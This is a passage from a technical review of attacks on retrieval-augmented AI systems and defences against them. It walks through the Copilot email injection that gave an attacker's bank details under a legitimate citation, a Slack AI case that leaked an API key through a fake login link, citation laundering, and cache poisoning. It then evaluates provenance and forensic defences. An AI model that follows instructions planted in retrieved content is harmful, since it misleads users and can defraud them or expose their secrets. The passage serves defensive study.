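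Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest refusing to reuse an entry if recomputation shows that its numbers differ too much from the correct ones. They haven't tested this rule. A suitable limit may be hard to find because harmless earlier text also changes the numbers considerably, so a strict limit would reject many legitimate entries.

Separate caches stop one user from contaminating another's entries. vLLM supports this with a "salt", a value that the operator can add to the hash of a prompt's first block. Users with different salts never share an entry, because every later block's cache key depends on the first. However, separate caches repeat work whenever several users need the same text.

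Separation doesn't help if the harmful text reaches the victim's own prompt. Suppose the search returns a false passage followed by a genuine one, and the system caches both. After the operator deletes the false passage, the cached numbers for the genuine one may still reflect it. Nobody has tested this case, but the 23.5% success rate for ordinary false statements suggests it could happen. The operator would need to delete every cache entry computed with the false passage earlier in the prompt, which requires a record of what came before each entry.

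The last option is to include all the earlier text in the cache key. KVBoost's *Cache Key Design*, the documentation of a small caching project, recommends this because a key made only from a passage's words leaves out its position and context. With a collision-resistant hash, this prevents both HijackKV and accidental errors from a changed context. However, it again limits reuse to identical prefixes. This is efficient when every question concerns the same long document, but a RAG system that fetches different passages each time would have to reprocess most of them.

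## Citations and other parts of an answer that users trust, 2024 to 2026

An employee who doubts an answer can open the source it cites, so a false answer is harder to detect if the attacker also controls the citation. In August 2024, researchers at the security company Zenity demonstrated this on Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Bargury (2024) presented the results at the Black Hat security conference in *Living off Microsoft Copilot*.

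In one exercise, an attacker emailed the victim. The email contained the attacker's bank details, worded to match a question about a supplier's account, and instructions about which source to cite. Copilot adds received emails to the collection it searches (Torkura, 2025, *AI Red Teaming*), and the victim doesn't have to open the email, according to TechTarget's *Zenity CTO on dangers of Microsoft Copilot prompt injections*. When the victim asked Copilot for the supplier's bank details, Copilot gave the attacker's account and cited a legitimate file. In the scenario in Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS*, the victim then transfers money to the attacker. The attack depended on the victim asking a question that the attacker could guess.

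Zenity Labs' *Phantom References in Microsoft Copilot* explains how the false citation was possible. Copilot's model wrote a short code containing a source's number, and the program on the user's screen turned the code into a link. An instruction could make the model cite any retrieved source for any sentence. Zenity describes no step in which Copilot compared the linked file with the sentence. If Copilot had cited the email, the user might have noticed that the bank details came from a stranger.

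Zenity Labs mentions no fix. In February 2026, Microsoft said it had added protections against prompt injection in Copilot and was continuing to add more, but this statement was general and did not describe a fix for false citations. In March, Underhill (2026) reported in *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot* that researchers at the security company Permiso had used text in emails to manipulate Copilot's summaries, so the protections were incomplete when Permiso tested them.

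MITRE added the Zenity case to ATLAS. MITRE's *LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation* describes using prompts to change parts of an answer so that it looks trustworthy. Those parts include the tone, links, suggested next steps, document metadata and citations. MITRE's *Citations* lists three variants: a wrong citation, an invented citation, and a correct citation of data that the attacker supplied.

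Links can do more direct harm than citations. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) describes a case in which a researcher posted a message in a public Slack channel and Slack AI indexed it. When a user asked for an API key, a kind of password for software, the answer showed a fake error message with a link to log in again. Clicking the link sent the key to the attacker.

### Existence, support and cause

In most systems, the model writes a citation marker as it writes any other word, by predicting what comes next, and software turns the marker into a link. Some systems add the citations after the model has finished the answer. Guo (2026), in *CiteShade*, points out that neither design requires the marker to name the source that determined the answer. The choice of which source to cite can depend on superficial features, such as a source's position in the prompt or, as Abolghasemi and colleagues found,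 its author label.

Three separate questions therefore apply to any citation. The table shows the usual answers for MITRE's three variants.

| Question | How to check | Invented citation | Wrong citation | Correct citation of a false document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Look it up | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does it support the claim? | Compare it with the claim | No | No | Yes |
| Did it cause the answer? | Remove or change it and ask again | No | Usually not | Yes |

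A false document with an accurate citation passes all three checks, so none of them shows whether a claim is true. They can only ensure that readers who open the source will find what the answer was based on.

### A wrong answer with a trusted source

In September 2026, Guo studied and named citation laundering, an attack that makes a model give a false answer and cite a trusted source that doesn't contain it. Unlike the Copilot attack, the main version of Guo's attack contains no instructions.

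The test used six open-weight models and 100 questions from each of two datasets, MultiModalQA and HotpotQA. Each model received a question and three sources. Two were genuine and the attacker controlled the third, so the evidence for the correct answer was always present. The attacker's source was a short encyclopedia-style article that stated the wrong answer as fact and ended with a sentence naming one of the genuine sources as confirmation.

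On MultiModalQA, the attack raised the share of answers that matched the attacker's chosen wrong answer from 1% to 68% with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the model Guo examined most closely. The paper's summary highlights this figure, but it doesn't measure laundering, which also requires the model to cite the chosen source. Only 13% of answers met both conditions. Without its final sentence, the article misled the model on 55% of the questions but achieved laundering on only 1%. Getting the model to give a false answer was much easier than controlling which source it cited.

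| Model | Cited the chosen source without an attack | Wrong answers, main attack | Laundering, main attack | Laundering, explicit instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 1% | 48% | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25% | 68% | 13% | 13% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 36% | 85% | 64% | 84% |
| Phi-4-mini | 41% | 88% | 27% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60% | 80% | 9% | 47% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% | 30% | 32% |

The highest laundering rate, 84%, came from a version of the attack that told Gemma-4-E4B what to answer and what to cite. A filter for injected instructions might catch that version. The main attack reached 64% with the same model.

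Guo concludes that a model's exposure depends on how readily it cites sources, not on its size. This is certainly true at the extreme, since a model that never cites can't give a wrong citation. Qwen2-VL-2B gave the attacker's answer to almost half the questions but hardly ever cited a source in the requested format. Asking for more citations also gives the attack more opportunities. A stricter prompt, which requested a citation at the end of every sentence with a claim, raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's laundering rate under explicit instructions from 13% to 29%.

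The results don't support a more general rule. Among the five models that cited sources, the rank correlation between the first column of the table and laundering in the main attack is zero. Five models are too few to be conclusive, but Gemma-4-E4B was by far the worst affected, even though without an attack it cited the chosen source less often than three of the others. According to Guo, it followed instructions most readily, and it sometimes repeated the attacker's instruction word for word. A tendency to copy phrases from the sources might therefore matter more than a tendency to cite them.

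The laundering rate could understate the harm because it counts only citations of the one source the attacker chose. Guo notes that when a misled model cited a different source, it typically cited the genuine one it would have used anyway. That citation would mislead a reader just as much.

In other respects, the test favoured the attacker. The attacker's article had to name the trusted source by its number in the prompt, and the test fixed that number in advance. In a real system, the number depends on the order of the search results, which the attacker can't see. Guo also put the trusted source in second place, where Qwen2.5-VL-3B cited it most often. Moving it there from first place raised laundering from 3% to 13% with explicit instructions. Guo argues that an attacker can often influence the order indirectly, for example through titles and dates, but didn't test this. In a separate test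 on about 500 documents, the attacker's articles appeared in the top five search results for 97% of the questions.

Some of the counts on HotpotQA are also unreliable because the scoring method matched the wrong answer anywhere in the text. It classed 13% of Qwen3-8B's answers as laundered before any attack and 19% during the main attack, so the attack probably had only a small effect on this model.

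### Measuring which source caused the answer

To find out which source caused an answer, Guo removes each source in turn and measures how much the model's predictions change. Let p(x) be the probability of a possible next word x when the model reads all the sources, and pᵢ(x) its probability without source i. The influence of source i is

Δᵢ = Σ p(x) × ln(p(x) / pᵢ(x))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. It is zero if removing the source changes nothing. Guo adds up the results for every position in the answer except the citation markers. If the answer cites source b, then

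causal citation gap = (largest Δᵢ) − Δ_b

The gap is zero if the cited source had the most influence and positive if another source had more.

Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened. An archive and a newspaper both give the correct year, 1932, but an attacker's page gives 1952. The model answers "1952" but cites the newspaper.

| Sources the model reads | Probability of "1952" | Probability of "1932" | Influence of the missing source |
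|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Without the archive | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Without the newspaper | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Without the attacker's page | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.36 |

The last figure is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) = 1.66 − 0.30 = 1.36. The gap is therefore 1.36 − 0 = 1.36, which shows that the newspaper didn't determine the answer. If the model had cited the attacker's page, the gap would be zero.

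The test can fail if the attacker supplies two pages that both say 1952. Removing either page leaves the other, so the probabilities hardly change and both pages appear to have little influence.

Real answers also contain more than one word, which complicates the results. The attacker's article had the most influence on only five of the 13 laundered answers from the main attack on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The cited source had the most influence on seven, so Guo classes those seven citations as honest. But Guo chose each cited source because it contained no evidence for the wrong answer, so a reader who opened it would not find the claim. By the paper's count, this selection failed for five of the 100 questions.

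This is probably because the measure covers the whole answer. Removing a genuine source can, for example, change how the model describes a film without changing which actor it wrongly names. Guo acknowledges that a measure limited to the factual content would be better. Guo writes in the paper's summary that deletion confirmed the attacker's source as the cause "in every measured case", but that result comes from simpler versions of the attack and a narrower measure, the probability of the wrong answer alone. Guo treats the five cases as the main result, but all 13 matter to a reader.

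### Checking whether the source supports the claim

A simple defence is to compare each claim with the source it cites. A laundered citation should fail this check because the source doesn't contain the claim. But Guo calls such checks insufficient and writes in a caption that the citation passes any check of the cited source.

The paper's results contradict that caption. Guo used a separate language model to check whether each cited source supported the claim it was cited for. The model rejected 11 of the 13 laundered answers from the main attack, and 12 of the 13 from the attack with explicit instructions.

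Guo's objection about false alarms is stronger. Without any attack, Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave 49 answers with citations, and the check rejected 29 of them (59%). It rejected 85% of the laundered answers, and the difference is too small for practical use. The true rate of false alarms is probably lower, because Guo counts all 29 rejections as mistakes. Some of the rejected citations may have been wrong, since the model answered only 46% of the questions correctly by a strict measure.

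Many of the false alarms came from sentences such as "This information is from source 2", which contain no claim to check. Guo argues that skipping them would create a loophole, because the attacker's article ends with a sentence of the same type. But that sentence states the wrong answer, so a check could test it. The software could also combine a sentence that has no claim with the claim before it, but Guo tried neither approach.

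The paper also correctly objects that a support check can't identify the source that caused the answer, because it reads only the cited one. But the system can reject an unsupported citation without knowing the cause. The results show only that one strict check produced too many false alarms with one small model, not that support checks in general can't stop citation laundering.

### Removing the most influential source

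Guo's own defence uses the causal citation gap. If an answer cites a source and the gap exceeds a threshold, the system removes the most influential source and regenerates the answer. Guo set the threshold so that at most 5% of outputs would exceed it without an attack.

| Defence | Laundered answers left, main attack (of 13) | Laundered answers left, explicit instruction (of 13) | Ordinary answers flagged without an attack |
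|---|---|---|---|
| Support check | 2 | 1 | 59% |
| Deletion defence | 7 | 3 | 5% or less, by design |

The deletion defence raises far fewer false alarms but misses about half of the laundered answers from the main attack. It can't detect the seven cases where the cited source had the most influence, because their gap is zero. During the main attack, it also wrongly flagged 15% of the answers with citations. The correct answer returned in about 40% of the flagged cases, which is an advantage over a check that only rejects citations.

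With three sources, the defence runs the model four times per answer, once with all the sources and once without each of them. With 20 sources, it would need 21 runs. A faster version, which tests only the most likely sources, needed three or four runs but caught five of the 13 laundered answers, while the full version caught six.

The defence also works poorly with models that cite more often, and Guo concedes that these are the models for which operators need it most. For Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, the gap was often large even without an attack. A threshold high enough to accept those ordinary answers detected no laundering, while a threshold of zero wrongly flagged 28% to 45% of answers.

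Guo also tested an attacker who knows about the defence and adds a short quotation from the trusted source to the false article. The quotation makes the trusted source more influential and the model more likely to cite it. Laundering rose from 13% to 21% without the defence and from 7% to 12% with it, although the share of wrong answers fell from 68% to 59%. The defence caught 43% of the laundered answers, compared with 46% before, so the attacker gained mainly by producing more of them, not by making each one harder to detect.

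A support check should be less sensitive to this change, because the trusted source still doesn't contain the wrong answer. Nobody has tested this prediction or the two defences together.

### Sources that the model cites but doesn't use

A citation can misrepresent the origin of a claim even without an attack. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, call a citation correct if the passage supports the claim, and faithful if the passage also influenced the claim. A citation is therefore correct but unfaithful when a model states a fact it learned in training and then cites a passage that happens to agree.

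To measure how often a model's claims came from memory, the researchers looked for answers containing a year or other number that also appeared in the retrieved passages. They replaced that number throughout the passages with a false one and asked the question again. A model that gave the false number had used the passages, and one that repeated the original had relied on memory. They tested six models on 800 questions each.

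| Model | Claims from memory | Share of those with a citation | Share of claims from the passages with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The four largest models cited sources about as often for remembered claims as for claims from the passages. A citation is therefore no evidence that the model used the source.

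The percentages in the first column depend on how much the researchers changed the numbers. Moving a year by two to five years gave rates of 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5% for Qwen2.5-14B, while moving it by 120 to 200 years gave 16.3% and 17.6%. Large changes can make a passage implausible, for example by dating a modern film to the 19th century, and Abbas and colleagues accept that they partly measured resistance to implausible evidence. An early version of the test also overstated the problem because the original year was still visible in passage titles. Correcting this reduced the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

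Qwen2.5-14B reacted in a third way in about a quarter of cases. Its answer gave the number from the passages but added a warning that the source seemed wrong, along with the number it had learned in training. The other models hardly ever did this. Such a warning could help expose a poisoned passage about a public fact, but not one about an organisation's private rules, and the same is true of TrustRAG's second stage.

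Abbas and colleagues also tested whether support checks could identify the claims made from memory. They used entailment models, which estimate whether one text follows from another. Such a model should score a claim from memory lower than a claim from the passages. The main entailment model did so in 45% to 55% of comparisons, which is no better than guessing. They argue that this failure is unavoidable, because a language model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer.

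That argument doesn't explain this result, though it makes sense for ordinary passages. The researchers had removed the original number from the passages, so the citations of remembered claims were wrong. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the claimed number for none of the 35 remembered claims and for 96.5% of the claims taken from the passages. Searching the cited passage for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The entailment models did not detect the difference and gave the remembered claims higher average scores.

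A system should therefore compare figures exactly, in addition to doing a general check of meaning. If the assistant answered "$90" and cited the travel policy, a search for "90" in the policy would expose the false citation. The search would not detect the attack if the attacker had edited the stored policy itself. Like Patil's patterns, it could miss a figure written in words. It could also match the same number in an unrelated sentence.

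The exact comparison wouldn't detect a claim that the model recalled from memory if the claim agrees with the unedited passage. A reader can still verify the claim in the cited source, so the harm is small. Where a claim came from matters more to an investigator trying to trace a false answer to a poisoned passage.

In this study, removing passages one at a time did little to identify the cause. Scores based on this method ranked a remembered claim as more suspicious in only 54% to 67% of comparisons. If several passages contain the same fact, removing one makes little difference even if the model relied on them.

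The best detector compared the model's predictions for the disputed number with all the retrieved passages and with none of them, and was right in 70% to 88% of comparisons. But it was given the number to examine. When it had to search the whole answer, its result for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 76% to 67%. The detector also measures whether the model can produce a number without the passages, rather than whether the model used them. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages for 220 of the claims, but in 191 of those cases it gave the number from the altered passage.

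Claims from memory are fairly rare, so even a good ranking produces many false alarms. Suppose a false alarm costs 1 and a missed claim costs c. If a share P of the flags is right, flagging is worthwhile when

c × P > 1 − P, or P > 1 / (1 + c)

If a false flag is as bad as a miss, more than half of the flags must be right for flagging to help. At best, 45% of the detector's flags were right, so it would do more harm than good. If a miss is three times as bad as a false flag, 25% is enough, and flagging reduced the weighted total of errors by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B and by 0% to 7% for the other five models.

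## Signatures, hashes and records of origin

Filters that look for strange wording, tight clusters or hidden commands fail when a false passage reads like the genuine ones around it. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend judging passages by their provenance (the record of where they came from and what was done to them) instead of looking for anomalies. RAND's short guide *Data Provenance* lists signatures, hashes and certificates as ways to check a document, alongside signals of reputation such as citation counts. Reputation is easier to fake than a signature, because an attacker can get other pages to cite a false one but can't sign it as the finance department without that department's key.

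### A chain of records for one document

Each step between the file and the answer needs its own record, because a hash covers only the data it was computed from. For the travel policy, the chain would have five records.

| Record | Contents | Signed by |
|---|---|---|
| File | Hash of the PDF, title, version number, dates of validity | The department that issued it |
| Extraction | Hash of the file, extractor version and settings, hash of the extracted text | The extraction service |
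| Passage | Hash of the extraction, position of the passage in it, hash of the passage with its metadata | The indexing service |
| Embedding | Hash of the passage, name and version of the embedding model, hash of the stored numbers | The indexing service |
| Retrieval | Question, time, hashes and ranks of the passages, version of the collection, answering model, citations, any cached answer | The answering service |

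A hash links each of the first four records to the next, and the retrieval record lists the passages behind an answer, so an investigator can trace an answer back to the file. The signed records are attestations. The extraction service's attestation means that a certain version of a program, with certain settings, produced this text from this file, but not that the text is right. Each service should have its own key, so that an intruder who takes over the answering service can't sign a false extraction.

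A passage's embedding needs a record because an attacker could replace it without changing the text, so that the search no longer finds the passage. A hash of the stored numbers would reveal the replacement. Recomputing the embedding is a stronger check, but different hardware can give slightly different numbers, so the system would have to compare the two embeddings by similarity instead of by hash.

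### Checks at ingestion and at each question

When a file arrives, the system verifies the signature, makes sure nobody has revoked the key, and checks that the key's owner may issue this kind of document. Without the last check, anyone in the company with a key could publish pension rules. The version number must also be higher than the current one, or an attacker could resubmit last year's file with its valid signature. At this stage, the system should compare the extracted text with the rendered page.

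For each question, the system only has to check the passages it retrieved, without reopening any files. It hashes each passage with its metadata, confirms that the hash belongs to the current version of the collection, and checks that the document hasn't expired or been withdrawn. It then writes the retrieval record.

The operator also has to decide what happens when a passage fails the check. *TrustRAG: Blockchain-Enhanced RAG* (Liu, Che and Li, 2026), which is unrelated to the clustering defence called TrustRAG, describes a strict protocol by Shukla and Joshi called Proof-Carrying Answers. The protocol releases a claim only if every passage that supports it passes the check, and otherwise declines to answer. An attacker who can edit the store can then no longer insert a false answer, but can still prevent a true one by damaging a passage it depends on.

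### A Merkle tree with four passages

Proof-Carrying Answers uses a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of many passages into a single value. With a hash function H and four passages, the calculation is

h₁ = H(passage 1 with its metadata), and likewise h₂, h₃ and h₄

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂)

h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

The operator signs only the root. To check passage 3, the system needs the passage, h₄ and h₁₂. It computes h₃ from the passage, combines h₃ with h₄ to get h₃₄, and combines h₁₂ with h₃₄ to get the root. If even one digit in the passage or its date has changed, h₃ and h₃₄ are different, and the computed root doesn't match the signed one.

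The proof for passage 3 consists of two hashes, and doubling the number of passages adds only one more. A collection of a million passages needs 20 hashes per proof, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes. Checking five retrieved passages then takes about 105 hash calculations, which is negligible compared with running a language model. After a legitimate edit, the system recomputes only the hashes between that passage and the root, and the operator signs the new root.

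An old root still has a valid signature, so an intruder who restored last month's entire collection, including its root, would pass the check unless the system knew which root was current. The operator can prevent this by numbering the roots and keeping the list where the intruder can't change it. The tree also shows only that a passage belongs to the collection, not that the search should have returned it or that no better passage was left out.

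### Failures that the records detect or miss

The next table compares four of these controls. "Records" means the control raises no alarm but keeps information that would help an investigator later. In every row except the one for the false signed document, the attacker has no signing key.

| Failure | Signature on the file | Extraction record | Passage hash with metadata | Retrieval record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
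| Passage edited in the store | Misses | Misses | Detects | Records |
| Date altered in the store | Misses | Misses | Detects | Records |
| Stale extraction of a changed file | Misses | Detects | Misses | Records |
| File whose text differs from its visible page | Misses | Records | Misses | Records |
| False but signed document | Records | Misses | Misses | Records |
| Wrong citation | Misses | Misses | Misses | Records |

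The system can detect a stale extraction because the file hash stored in the extraction record no longer matches the current file. To find the mismatch, it has to check the files regularly or whenever their owners change them.

No hash or signature detects the last three failures. A file with two readings is intact, and so is everything made from it. If an extractor turns out to have a flaw, the operator can still use the extraction record to find every document that the affected version processed. To detect a false signed document, the operator has to check its content. The retrieval record lists the passages that the model received, so the operator can use it to detect a citation of a document that the search never returned, but not a citation of a genuine passage that the model ignored.

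*ProvenAI* (2026), which describes a tool for measuring how retrieved documents relate to an answer, makes the same point about cryptographic records in general. Even if every document is authentic and every citation refers to a passage the system retrieved, passages outside the cited set can determine the answer. The paper recommends combining signed records with tests of how the answer changes when the sources change, for example when one is deleted.

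### RAGShield's first version

Patil's RAGShield is known for checking figures, but its first version, dated 1 April 2026, was a defence based mainly on provenance. It required signed documents and used trust labels that followed the content through the system.

Such labels usually follow a simple rule, where a text made from several sources gets the lowest label among them. If an assistant summarises a signed policy and an unsigned web page, the summary counts as unsigned, and so does any memory saved from it. The drawback is that labels can only go down. Software can't easily tell which passages influenced an answer, so it has to count every passage in the prompt, and a single unsigned one lowers the label of the whole answer. In a system that searches the web often, nearly everything would soon have the lowest label, and users would learn very little from it.

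Published attacks contradict another of Patil's claims, that the attack success rate cannot exceed the share of unattested documents. If the claim were true, an operator who had signed 99% of the collection could expect at most 1% of attacks to succeed. The attacks exceed the limit whether the share is measured over the whole collection or over the passages that the model reads.

| Attack | Share of false texts | Attack success rate |
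|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, five texts among at least 2.7 million | Under 0.0002% of the collection | 91–99% |
| CorruptRAG, one text among five retrieved | 20% of the passages read | 84–98% |

Search doesn't return passages at random, so the share of the collection is the wrong measure. The share of retrieved passages is a better one, but one passage can still outweigh four, as with CorruptRAG.

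A limit that does hold is

attack success rate ≤ share of attacked questions for which at least one false passage reaches the model

This limit counts only answers that the attack changed, and assumes that the attacker can influence the model only through the passages. If none of the attacker's text reaches the prompt and the attack doesn't keep any genuine passage out, the model receives the same input as before. When the system admits only signed documents, an outsider without a key can't get anything into the prompt, so the limit is zero. The protection comes from blocking all unsigned documents, so an operator who signs 99% of the collection and admits the rest unsigned loses most of it.

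In Patil's own tests of the first version, replacing documents in place succeeded 17.5% of the time, because an edit made after ingestion bypasses the ingestion checks. Hashing each passage again when a question is asked would detect such an edit, unless the person who made it could also sign the new version. The test collection had only 500 passages and the signatures were simulated, so the rate might be quite different in a real system. The later version uses real digital signatures.

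### An insider with a valid key

In that later version, Patil argues that signatures alone can't stop an insider. The proof takes three steps. The insider has a valid key, changes a figure in a document and signs the result. A defence that checks only the signature admits it, so the attack succeeds as often as it would without any defence:

success rate with signature checks = success rate with no defence

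This is true of anyone who can sign alone, even if they are honest. Patil cites SolarWinds, a software company that signed and distributed intruders' malicious code after they broke into its update system.

The argument doesn't cover every way of using signatures. The operator can require signatures from two people in different departments, so one stolen key isn't enough. Each key can also be limited to certain documents, so an attacker needs a key that covers the document they want to change. A signed file also shows whose key was used, which an edit in an open database doesn't. Requiring two signatures slows every routine update, and the second person may sign without reading, so the requirement makes most sense for documents in which a single wrong figure could be expensive.

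RAGShield also checks the figures and the timing of changes. According to Patil, an attacker must hold valid credentials, corrupt most of the sources and act during a permitted period, and the chance of all three is the product of the separate chances. If each were 10%, the product would be 0.1%. But multiplying is justified only if the three conditions are independent, and for an insider they often aren't. An official who prepares the annual tax update has a key, edits several of the publications and works during the permitted period as part of the job. If one official in ten were dishonest and all of them had this role, the chance would be 10%, which is 100 times the product. The additional checks are still useful against other attackers.

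### Expert votes and reputation scores

Someone other than the signer can also judge the content before the system uses it. *D-RAG* (Andersen, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) replaces the central database with a blockchain, a record that several parties keep and none can easily rewrite. Experts in a field form a community and vote on each proposed document before it enters their part of the collection. Liu, Che and Li explain that the voting is double-blind, so members don't know who proposed a document and nobody learns how they voted.

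Unlike a hash check, an honest expert could reject a false document that has a valid signature. The secrecy is meant to reduce bias, but it may make it harder to find out who proposed or approved a document that later proves false. The experts' time is a bigger obstacle. If five experts each spent five minutes on each of 10,000 documents, they would need about 4,200 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work for one person. Reviewing documents this way is reasonable for a few hundred clinical guidelines, but not for a company's shared folders.

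Liu, Che and Li's own system also uses expert committees. It registers hashes of each document and its embedding, combines the experts' hidden scores into one trust score, and publishes enough information for anyone to recompute the ranking. They acknowledge that a high score means the committee approved a document, which may still be false. They also acknowledge that the system can reveal when the service has tampered with a result but can't force the service to return one, and that it depends on enough participants being honest.

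*A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) scores whole sources instead of individual documents. Each source's owner keeps their own data, and a program on the Ethereum blockchain maintains public reliability scores. Several AI services can share these scores and update them through feedback. Liu, Che and Li report that, with some unreliable sources, the system performed about as well as a central one with fully reliable data. The blockchain protects the score calculations but doesn't ensure that the feedback is honest. Scores also reflect past behaviour, so a source with a good record could supply one false figure and keep most of its score.

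These designs suit groups of hospitals, regulators or banks that have no curator they all trust. Within a single company, a signed log with a copy in another department would protect against rewriting about as well and be far simpler.

### Proofs that the search was honest

When an outside company runs the search, the operator may want evidence that it returned the right passages. A zero-knowledge proof can provide that evidence by showing that a calculation was done correctly, without revealing the data behind it.

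*Atlas* (2026), which is unrelated to MITRE's catalogue, produces such proofs for HNSW, a common search method that follows links between similar embeddings instead of comparing the question with all of them. The provider first commits to a fixed version of its index, much as an operator signs a Merkle root. *Atlas* took 0.8 seconds to prove one search on SIFT1M, a standard benchmark for similarity search, and the client checked the 16.5-kilobyte proof in 40 milliseconds. Liu, Che and Li cite an earlier system that took 96 seconds to prove a search on a 37-gigabyte dataset and 3 seconds to check the proof. The two systems were tested on different data, so these times don't show exactly how much faster *Atlas* is.

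Even 0.8 seconds is a noticeable delay before every answer. *V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this delay by producing a proof only when the client challenges a result. The provider has to answer before it knows which results the client will challenge, so it can't return correct results only for those. If it falsified 5% of its results and the client challenged 50 at random, the client would have about a 92% chance of catching at least one. A provider that falsified only one answer would probably not be caught.

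These proofs cover the steps from the question's embedding to the list of passages. They don't cover how the provider made the stored embeddings or what the language model does with the passages. If a false passage in the index ranks first, the proof will correctly confirm that ranking.

| System | What a valid result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-Carrying Answers | The passage belongs to a signed collection | Whether the signer was right |
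| D-RAG | Experts approved the document | Whether the experts were right |
| Reliability scores on a blockchain | The source has a good record | Whether this document is correct |
| V3DB and Atlas | The search followed its rules on a fixed index | Whether the index contains false passages |

### Trusted sources and coverage

A rule that admits only signed or approved documents excludes most of the web. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, measured what a service gains and loses from this restriction. They studied Evrópuvefur, a publicly funded Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union, before an August 2026 referendum on resuming membership talks. The system answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 articles written by experts and approved by editors, and once by searching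 the web. Five experts reviewed 449 of the answers and marked any sources they considered unfit.

Reviewers objected to at least one source in 35% of the web-search answers they reviewed (65 of 187), nearly always because it was untrustworthy or irrelevant. They objected to the curated articles much less often, and only because the articles were out of date. But web search answered more of the questions. When the curated collection had no answer, the model said so instead of inventing one.

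Fluent, relevant web answers were as likely as others to rest on a source the experts rejected, so readers couldn't have judged the sources by the writing. Listing trusted domains in the prompt raised their share of citations only from 12% to 21%. An operator who wants to limit the sources should therefore do it in the search software.

The study probably exaggerates how much coverage a curated collection loses. The articles dated from 2011 to 2013 and had not been updated since, while many of the questions were about events in 2026. A maintained collection would cover more of them, but maintaining it would cost money. The questions were also generated by a language model, because the service had no users yet.

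The study also didn't include an attacker, so the 35% measures ordinary poor sources, not poisoning. Einarsson and colleagues mention a journalist who put an invented claim on a personal web page and found mainstream AI assistants repeating it within a day, but an outsider couldn't have inserted one into the 670 articles.

Which approach is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do compared with no answer. For drug doses or a company's own rules, declining is safer. For current events, a service that declined most questions would send people to other sources that may be no better. A service can also search the approved collection first, search the web only if that finds nothing, and label the two kinds of answer differently. Einarsson and colleagues are also wary of strict limits because a public body that decides which sources are trustworthy gains influence over political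 debate. They suggest that users could choose the permitted websites themselves.

### Tracing the harmful passage

Controls will sometimes fail, so the operator also needs a way to trace a false answer to its cause. The search should start with the retrieval record, which narrows it from millions of passages to the few that the model read. Repeating the question is less reliable because the attacker may have since deleted the false document. The system should therefore keep a copy of the retrieved text as well as its hash, because a hash can verify the text but can't restore it.

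There is little research on this stage. Xu and colleagues place four defences at the level of the stored collection. Two of them, D-RAG and Proof-Carrying Answers, control what enters or leaves the collection, and the other two trace the source of a false answer. RAGForensics, published in 2025, starts from an answer that somebody already doubts and uses specially written prompts to have a language model identify the responsible passages. *Who Taught the Lie?* scores each passage's responsibility from the retrieval results and the response.

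Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, present a method from June 2026, called TRACE, that needs no prior suspicion. It looks for words that have a strong influence on the model in several retrieved passages at once. The influence of token i is

influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x₁ … xₙ)‖, where the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to xᵢ

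Here, x₁ to xₙ are the embeddings of a passage's tokens, and y is the phrase "Yes, the answer is:". The formula measures how much a tiny change in one token's embedding would alter the probability that the model writes this phrase. The calculation requires the model's internal numbers, which an operator who rents a model through an API usually can't access.

TRACE takes the five most influential tokens in each passage, ignoring punctuation, very common words and words from the question. It joins adjacent tokens into phrases and treats any phrase that appears in enough of the passages as suspect. In the second stage, TRACE replaces y with the suspect phrase and repeats the calculation. If the same influential words again appear in several passages, it raises an alarm. Those words often include the attacker's chosen answer.

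The researchers tested six small open-weight models against PoisonedRAG, with five false texts and five retrieved passages per question. The number of passages that must agree affects how often the alarm is right.

| Setting | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | Over 90% for nearly all models | Higher than in the other settings |
| Balanced | 88% | 13% |
| Cautious | Lower than in the other settings | 8% |

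A false alarm rate of 13% is too high for checking every question. If one question in 1,000 retrieved poisoned passages, TRACE would detect about 88 of the 100 attacks in 100,000 questions but raise about 13,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be right. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend TRACE only as a first screening. It might be more useful for investigating reported wrong answers. If half of those reports came from poisoning, about 87% of the alarms would be right.

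The TRACE paper compares its method with its own version of RAGForensics. TRACE detected 95–100% of the attacks and RAGForensics 85–99%. TRACE took about 1 to 9 seconds per question, depending on the model, and RAGForensics took 5 to 17 seconds. But TRACE ran in its sensitive setting, and the comparison gives no false alarm rate for either method, so it shows that TRACE is faster but not that it is more accurate overall.

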